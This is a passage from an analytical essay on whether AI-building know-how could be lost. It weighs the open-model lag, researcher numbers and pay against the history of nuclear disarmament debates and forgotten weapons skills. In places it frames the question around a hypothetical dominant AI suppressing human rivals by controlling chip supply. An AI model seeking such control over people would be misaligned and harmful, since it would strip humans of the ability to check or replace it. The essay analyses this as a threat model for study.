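Agents can learn such habits through practice. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday on 242 tasks, each of which was to recreate a results chart that the researchers had removed from a paper. Faraday has only 27 billion parameters and uses GPT-5.5 for programming. It outscored both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not practised. It tended to build the mechanism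 that a paper described rather than take a shortcut to a chart that looked right. People can now copy a file that contains some of the judgement students used to learn from a supervisor.

Agents can also recover missing details from sources other than the paper. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Collins's division of tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is what authors leave out because they expect readers to know earlier work, and an agent can often find it in the code of related papers. Somatic knowledge is a practitioner's feel for the work, which the agent picks up by running its code and learning from the errors. Collective knowledge consists of a community's shared habits, which the agent infers by comparing many programs. On 40 recent papers, the agent's programs performed on average within about 10% of the official ones. The study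 can't show whether some knowledge is out of reach, because its definition of tacit knowledge covers only what an agent could recover from these sources.

Downloadable models can now do long pieces of this work. The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, reports that Qwen3.8-Max was given a paper on selecting training data, without any code, and reproduced all six main results in about five days. To do this, it wrote 7,600 lines of code and ran 33 training jobs. It then tried 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a maths test. This was only one paper, but it covered choosing data, a skill newcomers would otherwise have to learn from an expert.

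Agents are weaker at deciding what is worth doing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days on open research problems. It completed a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI report a similar division of labour, in which researchers let agents run the experiments but decide for themselves which results to trust.

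### Copying a method that nobody had published

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering, but kept the details secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek later released a comparable open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at 4.3 months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Epoch's figure for o1, which it calls a speculative guess, is ten times higher. Several other companies also had reasoning models within months.

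Outsiders now trail the leading companies by a fairly steady margin. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Those figures come from a general index, and estimates for particular abilities are longer. In September 2026 the lag was about seven months on Epoch AI's test of assembling furniture from photographs, and in October it was six to seven months in hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for hacking. FutureSearch reports that American government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

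These figures depend on how people measure the lag. The usual method finds when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Using this method, *How far behind is open-source AI* (2026) calculates that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model already scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51, and the method doesn't show how long open models would take to reach 60. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. Companies can also hold back their best models, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

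According to SemiAnalysis, the gap between AI companies moves in cycles. One company jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did and catch up. Most of the best Chinese models are open. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The lag of months may make secret know-how look easier to regain than it is, because the followers had help that people starting again might lack. Some of that help came from people who had the know-how, since researchers move between companies and talk to each other. What they know is lost if they die or can no longer work.

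The followers could also use the leaders' models. Training a new model on the output of a stronger one, often called distillation, passes on some of its abilities without revealing how anyone produced them. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens of output, roughly 16 gigabytes of text, were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. That much text fits on a phone. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on a hard maths contest, against 79.8% for R1, but a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the output of its Claude models. After a collapse, nobody could query the closed models, but people could still use open-weight models and saved output. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone is enough, because strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning.

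The knowledge that a method works would survive almost anything. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because other companies invest in a method once one has shown that it works. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

The followers were also experts already. DeepSeek had trained large language models before R1 and needed to work out only one new step. The lag therefore measures how quickly a skilled team with plenty of chips can copy an advance, and beginners would need at least that long. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), wrote that many Chinese companies roughly caught up with the best open models in only six months, and that some had started work on such models only after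 DeepSeek's success. Even those newer companies could hire trained engineers and study recent open models.

### How many people have the skill

The number of people with the skill depends on how skilled someone must be to count. The figures below are rough estimates based on public work, such as papers and code.

| Group | Approximate number | Time to join it |
|---|---|---|
| Have taken a course or finished a small project | Millions | A few months |
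| Work as machine-learning engineers | Several hundred thousand to a few million | Another one to three years |
| Publish research on AI | 200,000 to 500,000 | Two to six years, usually during a doctorate |
| Have helped to train a frontier model | 2,000 to 10,000 | Up to about two years after joining a company that trains one |
| Have led a very large training run | A few hundred | Several runs |

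The estimate of how many people have basic training is based on the 5.58 million AI projects on GitHub. One person can own several projects, but many students never post any. The number of working engineers is the least certain, because most companies keep their code private. About 207,000 public projects have at least ten stars, which suggests at least hundreds of thousands of competent AI programmers.

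For researchers, we can start from the 258,000 AI publications of 2024:

researchers = publications × authors per publication ÷ publications per author

Assuming four authors per publication and three publications per author, that gives about 340,000 people. The estimate rises to 520,000 if each author wrote two and falls to 210,000 if each wrote five. Many of them apply AI to other subjects and have never trained a language model. A smaller group publishes at the leading conferences. Salunkhe and colleagues drew on 3,414 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest, which would have roughly 10,000 authors at four per paper.

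People who have worked on frontier models are harder to count because companies don't publish who did what. Epoch AI's index includes recent models from at least nine American and Chinese companies. If 200 to 1,000 people at each have worked on data, training or the software that runs the chips, the total is about 2,000 to 9,000, plus those who have left. Far fewer have made the main decisions in a large run. Five engineers at Meta trained a model of 175 billion parameters, so a few dozen decision-makers per company seems a reasonable guess.

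People can move up faster than the table suggests if they already have related skills. Argonne National Laboratory can teach its supercomputer users to train language models in a short course because they already know how to run programs on thousands of chips. Companies also hire researchers soon after their degrees and give them access to large machines that no university course provides.

People gain experience of large training runs slowly because each run takes weeks or months. The Salamandra team trained its smallest model in 36 days and the next in 49, and expected the largest to take about 215. Someone who follows whole runs of that length sees one or two a year. Small models allow much faster practice, since a nanochat run takes about two hours, but the hardware failures and instabilities of large runs rarely occur when training them.

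### What the salaries show

Companies would have little reason to pay so much for the few people who know all this if others could learn it quickly. Epoch AI notes that the richest AI companies pay "exorbitant amounts" for the best researchers and often hire them away from each other. Even junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

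Experience seems to speed up AI development. Meta hired heavily for its new Superintelligence Labs and released Muse Spark in April 2026. The model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the 155.3 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Meta also had an enormous number of chips, so we can't tell how much of this result is due to the new staff.

But high pay doesn't mean the skill would take long to replace. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and one researcher's judgement makes that spending 1% more effective. That researcher is worth $100 million a year to the company, even if someone else could learn to do the same within two years. When rivals are four months apart, companies pay to avoid that wait.

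Part of the price is also for explicit knowledge that a company has kept secret. A researcher who changes jobs remembers which experiments failed, and much of that could fit in a few pages of notes. Companies also pay junior staff mostly for talent, since new graduates have little experience. DeepSeek followed o1 within months, though it pays its junior staff about half as much, even after adjusting for prices.

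Companies that could not hire experienced people have mostly caught up anyway, between a few months and a little over a year late. This makes salaries weaker evidence that tacit knowledge is scarce. That delay can decide which company leads the market, but it would protect a dominant AI from human rivals only if the AI could put itself beyond their reach within a year.

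## The argument that nuclear weapons cannot be disinvented

Before language models existed, people argued about whether the world could give up nuclear weapons once it knew how to make them. Defenders of nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with unbearable damage in return, argued that nuclear weapons can't be disinvented. Ward Wilson, an American writer who campaigns for nuclear abolition, lists this among the five main arguments for keeping the weapons in his 2013 Carnegie Council talk *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons*. He reckons that people have won debates with it for 50 years.

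The argument about rival AIs also starts from the premise that the knowledge will not disappear. In the nuclear case, people have drawn opposite conclusions from that premise.

### Thatcher's version

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister from 1979 to 1990, often said that nuclear weapons cannot be disinvented. In April 1986 she answered a letter from Bruce Kent of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, who wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. In her reply, *Open letter on nuclear disarmament* (Thatcher, 1986), she agreed that an ideal world would have no weapons of mass destruction, and added, "But they exist, and they cannot be disinvented."

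The saying adds little to the case against Kent. If Britain scrapped its warheads and the Soviet Union kept its thousands, Britain would be open to blackmail even if every physicist forgot how to make more. The saying matters more against proposals for everyone to disarm. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed this in the late 1980s, and Thatcher rejected the idea in several television interviews. By then she worded the claim more carefully, saying that nobody could disinvent the *knowledge* of nuclear weapons, since governments can dismantle the weapons themselves.

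Taken together, the interviews contain an argument with five steps:

1. The knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons will persist.
2. So a state that gave them up, or never had them, could still make them.
3. Sooner or later an aggressive ruler will want to.
4. If nobody else had them, that ruler would win.
5. So other countries must keep nuclear weapons ready.

In her *TV Interview for CBS*, Thatcher compared the knowledge of nuclear weapons with the knowledge of dynamite and added that tyrants will continue to be born. In her *TV Interview for Soviet Television*, recorded in Moscow in 1987, she argued that if a conventional war started, both sides would race to build a nuclear weapon and the first to succeed would win. In her *TV Interview for Channel 4 (Gorbachev visit)*, she concluded that only equally strong nuclear weapons in other hands could deter a tyrant.

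Only the first step of the argument is about knowledge, and it can't support the conclusion alone. In the same Moscow interview, Thatcher said that Britain had destroyed its chemical weapons in the late 1950s, and welcomed Gorbachev's agreement to inspections so that other countries could destroy theirs. Knowledge of how to make poison gas is no easier to erase than knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Thatcher treated the two differently because she believed nuclear weapons had kept the peace in Europe for forty years.

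The argument also doesn't determine how many weapons to keep. Thatcher saw the permanence of the knowledge as a reason not to go to zero, but she still wanted the superpowers to halve their largest missiles within five years, and she described Britain's four missile submarines as a minimum deterrent, about 2.5% of the Soviet number.

Opponents of abolition tend to conflate two claims, that governments could never eliminate nuclear weapons and that they could but would regret it. The Spectator's *Nuclear Inevitability* (1987), for example, called the pursuit of complete nuclear disarmament as dangerous as it was futile. Anyone who thinks a disarmed world would be unstable has to explain what would happen in it, which is the most interesting part of the dispute.

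### Knowledge as a deterrent

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, accepted that the knowledge is permanent and used that fact to argue for abolition. McFarlane (1984), in a review of Schell's book *The Abolition*, traces the idea to his earlier book *The Fate of the Earth*. Schell argued that the world was then a moment away from annihilation. If governments took the warheads off their missiles, annihilation would be delayed by the time it takes to put them back. If they took the warheads apart, it would be delayed by the time it takes to rebuild them, which might be months or years. People would still know how to make the weapons, but they would have much longer to change their minds.

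In *The Abolition* (1984), Schell went further and argued that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could itself deter. A reader, John Clarke, set out the reasoning in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*. Governments say they keep nuclear weapons only to deter others. They could dismantle the weapons and still deter, because anyone who broke an agreement to disarm could expect the others to rearm too. Schell hoped experts could confirm that about a month would be enough to rearm.

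Clarke complained that Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, had reviewed the book without addressing this argument. Zuckerman replied that the nuclear powers wouldn't disarm, partly because a country that had really got rid of everything could not rearm within about a month.

A little arithmetic shows when that objection matters. Suppose one government cheats and needs *a* days to make usable weapons. The others notice after *d* days and then need *b* days to make their own. The cheater is the only armed government for

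monopoly = d + b − a

days, or not at all if the result is negative. The numbers below are invented.

| What the cheater does | Days others need to rearm | Days until others notice | Days of monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from nothing, needs 30 days | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Starts from nothing, needs 365 days | 365 | 10 | 10 |
| Kept finished bombs and reveals them at once | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Kept finished bombs and reveals them at once | 365 | 0 | 365 |

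If every state has actually disarmed and all can rebuild equally fast, a state that secretly rebuilds keeps its monopoly only for as long as its rebuilding stays secret, however slow rebuilding is. Slow rebuilding becomes dangerous when a state has kept a secret stock, because the others have to start from nothing. Zuckerman's objection is therefore strongest when combined with the claim that governments could hide bombs.

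McFarlane objected instead to Schell's expectation that governments would also keep the agreement for fear of shame before the rest of the world. He saw no sign in the recent arms build-up that the superpowers cared about their moral standing. This objection doesn't affect the main mechanism, since even a government without shame would have to expect its rivals to rearm if it broke the agreement.

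In *The Gift of Time*, Schell (1998) kept the premise that nuclear weapons cannot be disinvented. He observed that a few governments had held the secret of the bomb during the Cold War, but magazines now published it. He still called the future of the weapons a matter of choice, since the Cold War that had produced them was over.

### Latent capacity as a schedule

Thomas Schelling, a Nobel prize-winning economist who did much to develop the theory of deterrence, thought that a world in which governments had given up their nuclear weapons but could all rebuild them would be frightening.

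The argument starts from what it means to "have" the bomb. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and two years later Schelling asked in an article whether India had the bomb. He concluded that people who asked this mainly wanted to know whether India had the experts, laboratories and equipment to make a weapon, not whether it had one in storage. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army: "not really, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today."

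In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) argued that a government's ability to make nuclear weapons is usefully described by a schedule of how many weapons, and of what size, it could have by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. Schelling guessed that India, after giving up its weapons, might need a few weeks or less to make new ones, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

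Three invented countries, none of which has any nuclear weapons, show what a schedule adds.

| Country | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept trained staff and a store of weapons material | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Has reactors and engineers but no weapons material | 0 | 2 | 60 |
| Has good universities and no nuclear industry | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three countries can read the same physics textbooks. They differ in staff, equipment and, above all, fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. It is true that all three "have the knowledge", but a worried neighbour learns almost nothing from that. Similarly, if every country can download the same AI papers, we would still want to know how capable a model each could train, and by when.

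Schelling then argued that if governments had schedules like the first country's, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." At the first sign of a major war, each would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild, so each would start. Whoever finished first could use the new weapons on the others' laboratories and stocks, or threaten to, and demand that they let inspectors in to dismantle the facilities. A government that expected this would want to move first. Schelling predicted that the United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps a dozen other countries would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans", with targets already chosen and regular drills.

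The arithmetic above is flawed because it assumes that the others can still rebuild once the cheater is armed. If the first few bombs destroy their facilities, rearming could take so long that the cheater's monopoly is effectively permanent, and the surviving physicists' knowledge wouldn't deter anyone. A country with missiles on submarines can wait in a crisis because an enemy can't destroy them all first. Schelling recalled that the United States took a couple of decades to make its forces that safe. Laboratories and stores of plutonium would be easier to destroy than those forces.

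Schelling still favoured large cuts to the American and Russian arsenals. His main complaint was that nobody had worked through what would happen if war broke out in a disarmed world. He also gave credit to a taboo against using nuclear weapons, which had held for more than 63 years and through about eight wars in which one side had them. It's hard to know whether the taboo would be weaker or stronger in a world that had given the weapons up.

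### Technologies that people abandon

In *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, Wilson grants that nobody can disinvent nuclear weapons but points out that nobody has ever disinvented anything. Wilson compares calling the weapons permanent for that reason to claiming that a person is immortal because nobody can reverse their birth. Technologies go away when people stop using them, and the knowledge usually remains in libraries.

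In an essay for Common Dreams, Wilson and the biologist David Barash give examples of abandoned technologies. The Stanley company sold more than ten thousand steam cars between 1897 and 1927, and penny-farthing bicycles were popular in the 1870s and 1880s. Both now belong in museums. The hand mortar was a gun from the 1600s that fired grenades. The soldier had to light the grenade's fuse, push it down the barrel, pick up the gun, aim and fire, and the grenade could go off in the barrel or land among friendly troops. Any ruler could have armed soldiers with hand mortars, but armies dropped them without any treaty because they were dangerous and not much use.

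These examples refute the claim that people will go on making whatever they know how to make. Barash and Wilson write that this point isn't in itself a strong case against nuclear weapons, and that governments should actively restrict the weapons and eventually abolish them.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and the penny-farthing is weaker than it looks. People abandoned the penny-farthing when better bicycles arrived, and it stayed abandoned because each of them was better off without it. But a ruler who secretly kept the only nuclear weapons in the world might be much better off, which is what worried Thatcher. The comparison therefore depends on whether nuclear weapons are useful.

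Ward Wilson thinks nuclear weapons aren't useful. Most targets in war are the size of a building or smaller, so a nuclear weapon destroys most of a city to hit one of them, and the wind can carry radiation back over the attacker's own troops. Wilson also argues that Japan surrendered in 1945 because the Soviet Union entered the war, and that Japan's leaders blamed the bomb because this was less embarrassing. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since, but this is only weak evidence for his view, because defenders of deterrence would also expect the weapons to go unused if they worked.

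Wilson responds separately to the possibility that a ruler builds a secret arsenal. Once other countries found out, they would start to rebuild their own, and most could finish within six months, perhaps within 90 days. By informed estimates, a country could make at most about 100 weapons in secret. Wilson considers possible targets, such as fleets, armies, air bases and economic centres, and concludes that 100 weapons could not defeat every major power at once in so short a time. The list leaves out the targets Schelling had in mind, the places where the other countries would rebuild their weapons.

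This answer also relies on Schell's argument that the knowledge is permanent. The ruler fails because everyone else remembers how to make the bomb. If the knowledge could disappear, a disarmed world would be less safe against a cheater who had kept some bombs.

Wilson's examples are a poor guide to AI. People gave up steam cars because they preferred other cars, but companies spend enormous sums on AI because it is useful to them, and they would want it back if they lost it. If people ever chose to stop building more capable AI, it would probably be because they had come to think it too dangerous. A single company or country might still gain by carrying on, much as Thatcher's tyrant would.

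### How well a government could hide

Schelling wrote that a government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator, or at the bottom of a well, where the water would block its radiation. He thought only a whistle-blower could put its secrecy in doubt. He expected responsible governments to hide some, since each would have to assume the others were doing the same.

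Alex Bollfrass, then working on disarmament at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, replied a few months later in *Freezer Burn, Part I* (2009). He distinguishes three ways to cheat, and Schelling's refrigerator is relevant to only one of them.

A government could seize nuclear material that it had declared, for instance from its power industry, but inspectors would notice at once. Other governments would then either stop the programme with conventional forces or rearm, which would put the world back where it is today.

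A government could secretly make new material, but Bollfrass argues that others would probably find out fairly soon, as they did with Iran's enrichment plant near Qom and, he writes, with every other covert weapons programme so far. This record is less reassuring than it seems, because it leaves out any programme that nobody has discovered. Bollfrass also concedes that the United States knew about the programmes in South Africa, Israel and Pakistan, and the world may not have acted on what it knew.

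Lastly, a government could hold back warheads or material from the start. Only the nine countries that already have unmonitored material could do this. Seven of them have so little that inspectors could check their declarations with great certainty. The United States and Russia made so much during the Cold War that even a thorough check would leave uncertainty about several hundred bombs' worth of material, and Bollfrass accepts that either could hide at least several dozen bombs.

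This is a large concession, because several dozen hidden bombs is the dangerous case in the arithmetic above. The proposed remedy, from a 1996 paper by the physicist Steve Fetter, is for governments to exchange records of their stockpiles early, while they still have thousands of warheads and little reason to lie. Each side can then check whether the other's records are consistent with one another and with its own old satellite pictures. Faking records is risky because neither side knows what the other saw. Many years of exchanging and checking records would reduce the doubt, though Bollfrass doesn't say by how much.

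Other critics of Schelling add that nobody would leave bomb material in a refrigerator, because a government would have to protect it from thieves, and guards and fences attract attention. The government would also need experts who practised building weapons, since people who never practised might fail when it mattered. Inspectors could look for specialists rehearsing in a suitable building. If skill in weapons design fades without practice, a hidden programme needs more people and is easier to find.

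Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, agrees with Schelling that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm, but doubts that a race to do so in a crisis would create an irresistible urge to strike first. A few nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but Bollfrass argues that wars end when armies lose. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the Confederates gave up only when their armies were surrendered. Bollfrass also argues that governments would not have disarmed unless they had come to believe this, improved relations between the United States and Russia, and agreed on how to punish violations, whereas Schelling imagines today's world with only the weapons removed.

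That criticism is fair, since no government would scrap its last bomb while it expected to need it in a war. But the conditions that made disarmament possible would have to last as long as the knowledge of how to build the bomb. A government that trusted its neighbours when it disarmed might find them under different governments thirty years later, and Thatcher's remark about tyrants applies to those governments as well.

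### A ban that someone has to keep up

Both sides of this dispute accept that people would remember the basic physics of the bomb. They disagree about how quickly a government could rebuild its weapons, whether others would notice and what it would gain. Permanent knowledge therefore doesn't determine whether a technology is used, but it means that a ban must be maintained indefinitely, because the ability to break it remains. In *The Power of Abolition*, Schell accepts that nobody can entirely erase the latent capacity of nations, and so proposes that governments take further steps "below zero" after the last weapon is gone to make rebuilding harder.

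The first serious plan for controlling the bomb sought to control the technology without trying to erase knowledge of the physics. Christopher Ford, in an article for the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), describes this plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American proposal of 1946. It would have created an international Atomic Development Authority to take all the technologies for making nuclear weapons out of national hands, while still letting countries benefit from nuclear power. The United States put a version of the idea, the Baruch plan, to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

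Input control means preventing a technology by controlling the scarce things it needs. Fissile material suits this approach because it is hard to make and leaves traces, and advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. How hard a ban is to maintain depends on how many such inputs there are to watch and how long a cheater would need to replace them. A dominant AI that wanted no rivals would also have to control these inputs. Lasting human knowledge of how to build AI would not make this impossible, but the dominant AI would have to keep controlling them indefinitely.

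## Evidence that weapons design can be forgotten

Thatcher, Schell and Schelling drew different conclusions about disarmament, but all assumed that people would go on knowing how to make the bomb. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi challenged part of that assumption. They accepted that the physics and much of the engineering are permanently in print, but argued that the bomb could be uninvented if work on it stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, because the surviving diagrams, manuals and old warheads would not be enough to copy from.

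The last practitioners would be around for roughly two generations. Someone who was 30 when the work stopped might retire at 65 and still answer questions at 85, which is 55 years later.

MacKenzie and Spinardi did not argue that such a halt was likely or desirable. They were answering a 1983 claim by a group of Harvard scholars that nobody can undo the discovery of nuclear weapons any more than the discovery of fire. The Harvard group also wrote that a disarmed world could reinvent the weapons, but it assumed that the necessary knowledge would survive intact. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for evidence in the history of the first bomb laboratory, in interviews with designers, and in the records of the countries that built the bomb later.

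### How Los Alamos outgrew its plans

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five lectures to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the American wartime bomb laboratory. They show that the idea of the bomb was essentially complete before the laboratory had done any work. Some physicists thought the rest would be trivial. Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller not to join, saying that a bomb would be easy to put together once somebody had produced the material for it.

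Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors that made it. Most of the rest came from practical work that the physicists had expected to be simple. They had planned to buy one major component from the military, but nobody made a suitable one, so they had to design most of it themselves. In 1944 they had to abandon one of their designs because of an unexpected measurement, and Oppenheimer nearly resigned.

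The replacement design relied on a branch of physics they knew less well. A later official history described their early work on it as "too formal and mathematical". Most of the simple, intuitive ideas that helped them really understand it came from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British physicist with long experience of the subject. The laboratory also hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling very small samples.

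Some of what Los Alamos lacked in 1943 was explicit knowledge that nobody had yet produced. The measurement that upset the plans in 1944, for example, gave a number that anyone can now look up. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the rest of the missing knowledge might also have been explicit, but from metallurgy or engineering instead of physics. They think the history suggests otherwise, but admit that the historians they relied on were not asking this question. The growth of Los Alamos is good evidence that physics alone was not enough in 1943, but weaker evidence about people starting today, who could read much of what those 3,000 people found out.

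### What the designers could not write down

More recent evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, almost all American, including designers and computing specialists. By the late 1980s, designing a warhead had become fairly routine. Designers used programs of 100,000 to a million lines on some of the world's fastest computers, so if written knowledge could replace judgement anywhere, it should have done so in their work.

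The designers denied that it had. One of them said the programs explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. Another called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured size of the explosion came within 25% of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. The laboratories adjusted their programs until they reproduced the results of earlier tests, but several models could fit the same result. Each might work in some circumstances and be badly wrong in others, and the designers couldn't tell in advance which.

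The designers used "judgement" to mean largely a sense of when to trust the program. One of them tried to put it all into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". New designers already had a background in physics, but needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. They learned by working beside senior designers, who also reviewed their proposals. In the late 1980s one interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States, and another put the figure nearer seventy. The first interviewee said the number had peaked at eighty around 1976.

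Factories depended on unwritten skill too. In 1987 staff at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, told Congress that the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure that someone else could make the same weapon. Production workers learned to make up for what it left out. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, a designer had to decide whether it mattered, and Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. Even old designs were hard to reproduce exactly, because suppliers had closed, safety rules had changed and new batches of material always differed slightly from the old ones.

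These witnesses had a motive to stress the need for judgement that only tests could train, because governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests and this need strengthened the laboratories' case against it. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban also accepted that judgement was necessary. The computing specialists might have liked to say that their programs were sufficient, but they didn't.

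A second weakness, which is harder to answer, is that most of the interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons that left little margin for error. One of them remarked that much of the physics of larger, simpler weapons is "quite forgiving." The interviews are therefore poor evidence about the minimum a beginner would need, though they are good evidence about what it takes to maintain an advanced arsenal.

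### Countries that already had the plans

The best evidence about beginners is the record of later national programmes. If written knowledge were enough, a country with a detailed description of a working bomb should have needed much less time than the Americans, who had none. The table below uses the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Direct help from people with experience | Tried to copy an earlier design |
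|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 (first weapon) | about 11 | Unclear | Unclear |
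| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 (first weapon) | 8 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pakistan | about 1974 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Reportedly |
| Iraq | mid-1970s | None by 1991 | More than 15 without success | Very little | Unclear |

The Soviet Union had the best documents, including a detailed description of the American design that Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked on central parts of it, passed to Soviet intelligence. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. The work had Stalin's highest priority, but it still took four years. Khariton later said that the Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. The stolen plans saved them some effort because they could pursue fewer approaches at once.

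Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Their agreement with the Americans obliged them to leave their records behind, so they helped to write a manual from memory. Fuchs contributed a good deal, because his spying had left him with an excellent memory of other people's work. The scientists could list the parts of the bomb and explain the principle clearly. But each of them had seen only some of the work, and they knew what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make it.

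The first British plans, in 1944, were for fewer than 400 people in all of atomic energy research. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The British had wanted to copy a design that had already worked because it was safer, but they had to change the design in 1950 and again in 1951. Lack of skill was only part of the reason for the delay. Other government bodies were also reluctant to release trained staff, and Britain had less to spend on producing fissile material.

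China had less help than it had expected. The Soviet Union broke its 1957 promise to provide a prototype, and Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers who came to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The designers shredded their papers when they left in 1960, but the Chinese read some of the pieces and found them useful. The programme took about nine years and involved several hundred thousand people, many of them peasants who had learned to look for uranium.

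Pakistan may be the closest thing to a pure test of whether written instructions are enough to build a bomb. American officials said that China had given it the complete design of a bomb that had already worked, but that Pakistan still needed several years to master the most difficult part. However, one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources doubted the story.

They acknowledge that the first test in every overseas programme seems to have succeeded, which counts against their argument. If the necessary skill belonged to a few small groups, we would expect outsiders to fail at least occasionally.

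The early failures happened at Livermore, which had much better access to written knowledge than any foreign country. When it opened in September 1952, only a few of its staff had designed weapons before. It could use the American stock of fissile material, and staff with the right clearance could read the documents at Los Alamos, but the two laboratories were on bad terms and their staff rarely worked side by side. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first left its tower standing. A third test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had its first success in March 1955.

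Livermore's failure is weak evidence that a laboratory needs experienced people as well as papers, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and new ideas often fail even in experienced hands. The successes of foreign programmes may reflect caution as much as easily acquired skill, since each had spent a fortune on a very small amount of material and so had a strong reason to prepare for years before its first test.

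### Whether a country can buy the skill

The weapons programmes of the 1940s and 1950s had to make almost everything themselves. Thanks to black-boxing, a newer programme can buy much of it as machines and software. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that by 1995, a computer as fast as those the American laboratories had used in the early 1970s was neither hard to find nor expensive. Companies also sold software derived from the laboratories' own.

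Using a machine also takes some skill. Collins, who studied the TEA laser, argued that even a pocket calculator requires tacit knowledge to use. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that this kind of knowledge doesn't matter, because a skill that any engineering graduate can be expected to have will not hold anyone up. Black-boxing therefore only has to replace scarce skills with common ones to remove the barrier.

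Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was determined and very well funded, and the country had a fairly large trained workforce. Iraqi scientists had searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialised equipment from companies in six Western countries and Japan. Yet when international inspectors examined the programme in unusual detail after the 1991 Gulf War, they found at least five successive designs, none of them final. Each was better than the one before, but an American designer called them "all primitive". Two analysts identified a lack of skilled staff as the programme's great weakness, and it slowed both the design of the weapon and the production of material for it.

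Iraq had other problems too. An Israeli air raid in 1981 disabled the reactor that may have been meant to supply its plutonium, and the programme had to turn to a harder route. Other governments also intercepted some of its purchases. So we can't infer from this case how long a country with the same equipment and no interference would have taken. But it does show that money, textbooks and imported machines built for experienced users didn't quickly turn capable scientists into weapons designers.

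### What the dates leave out

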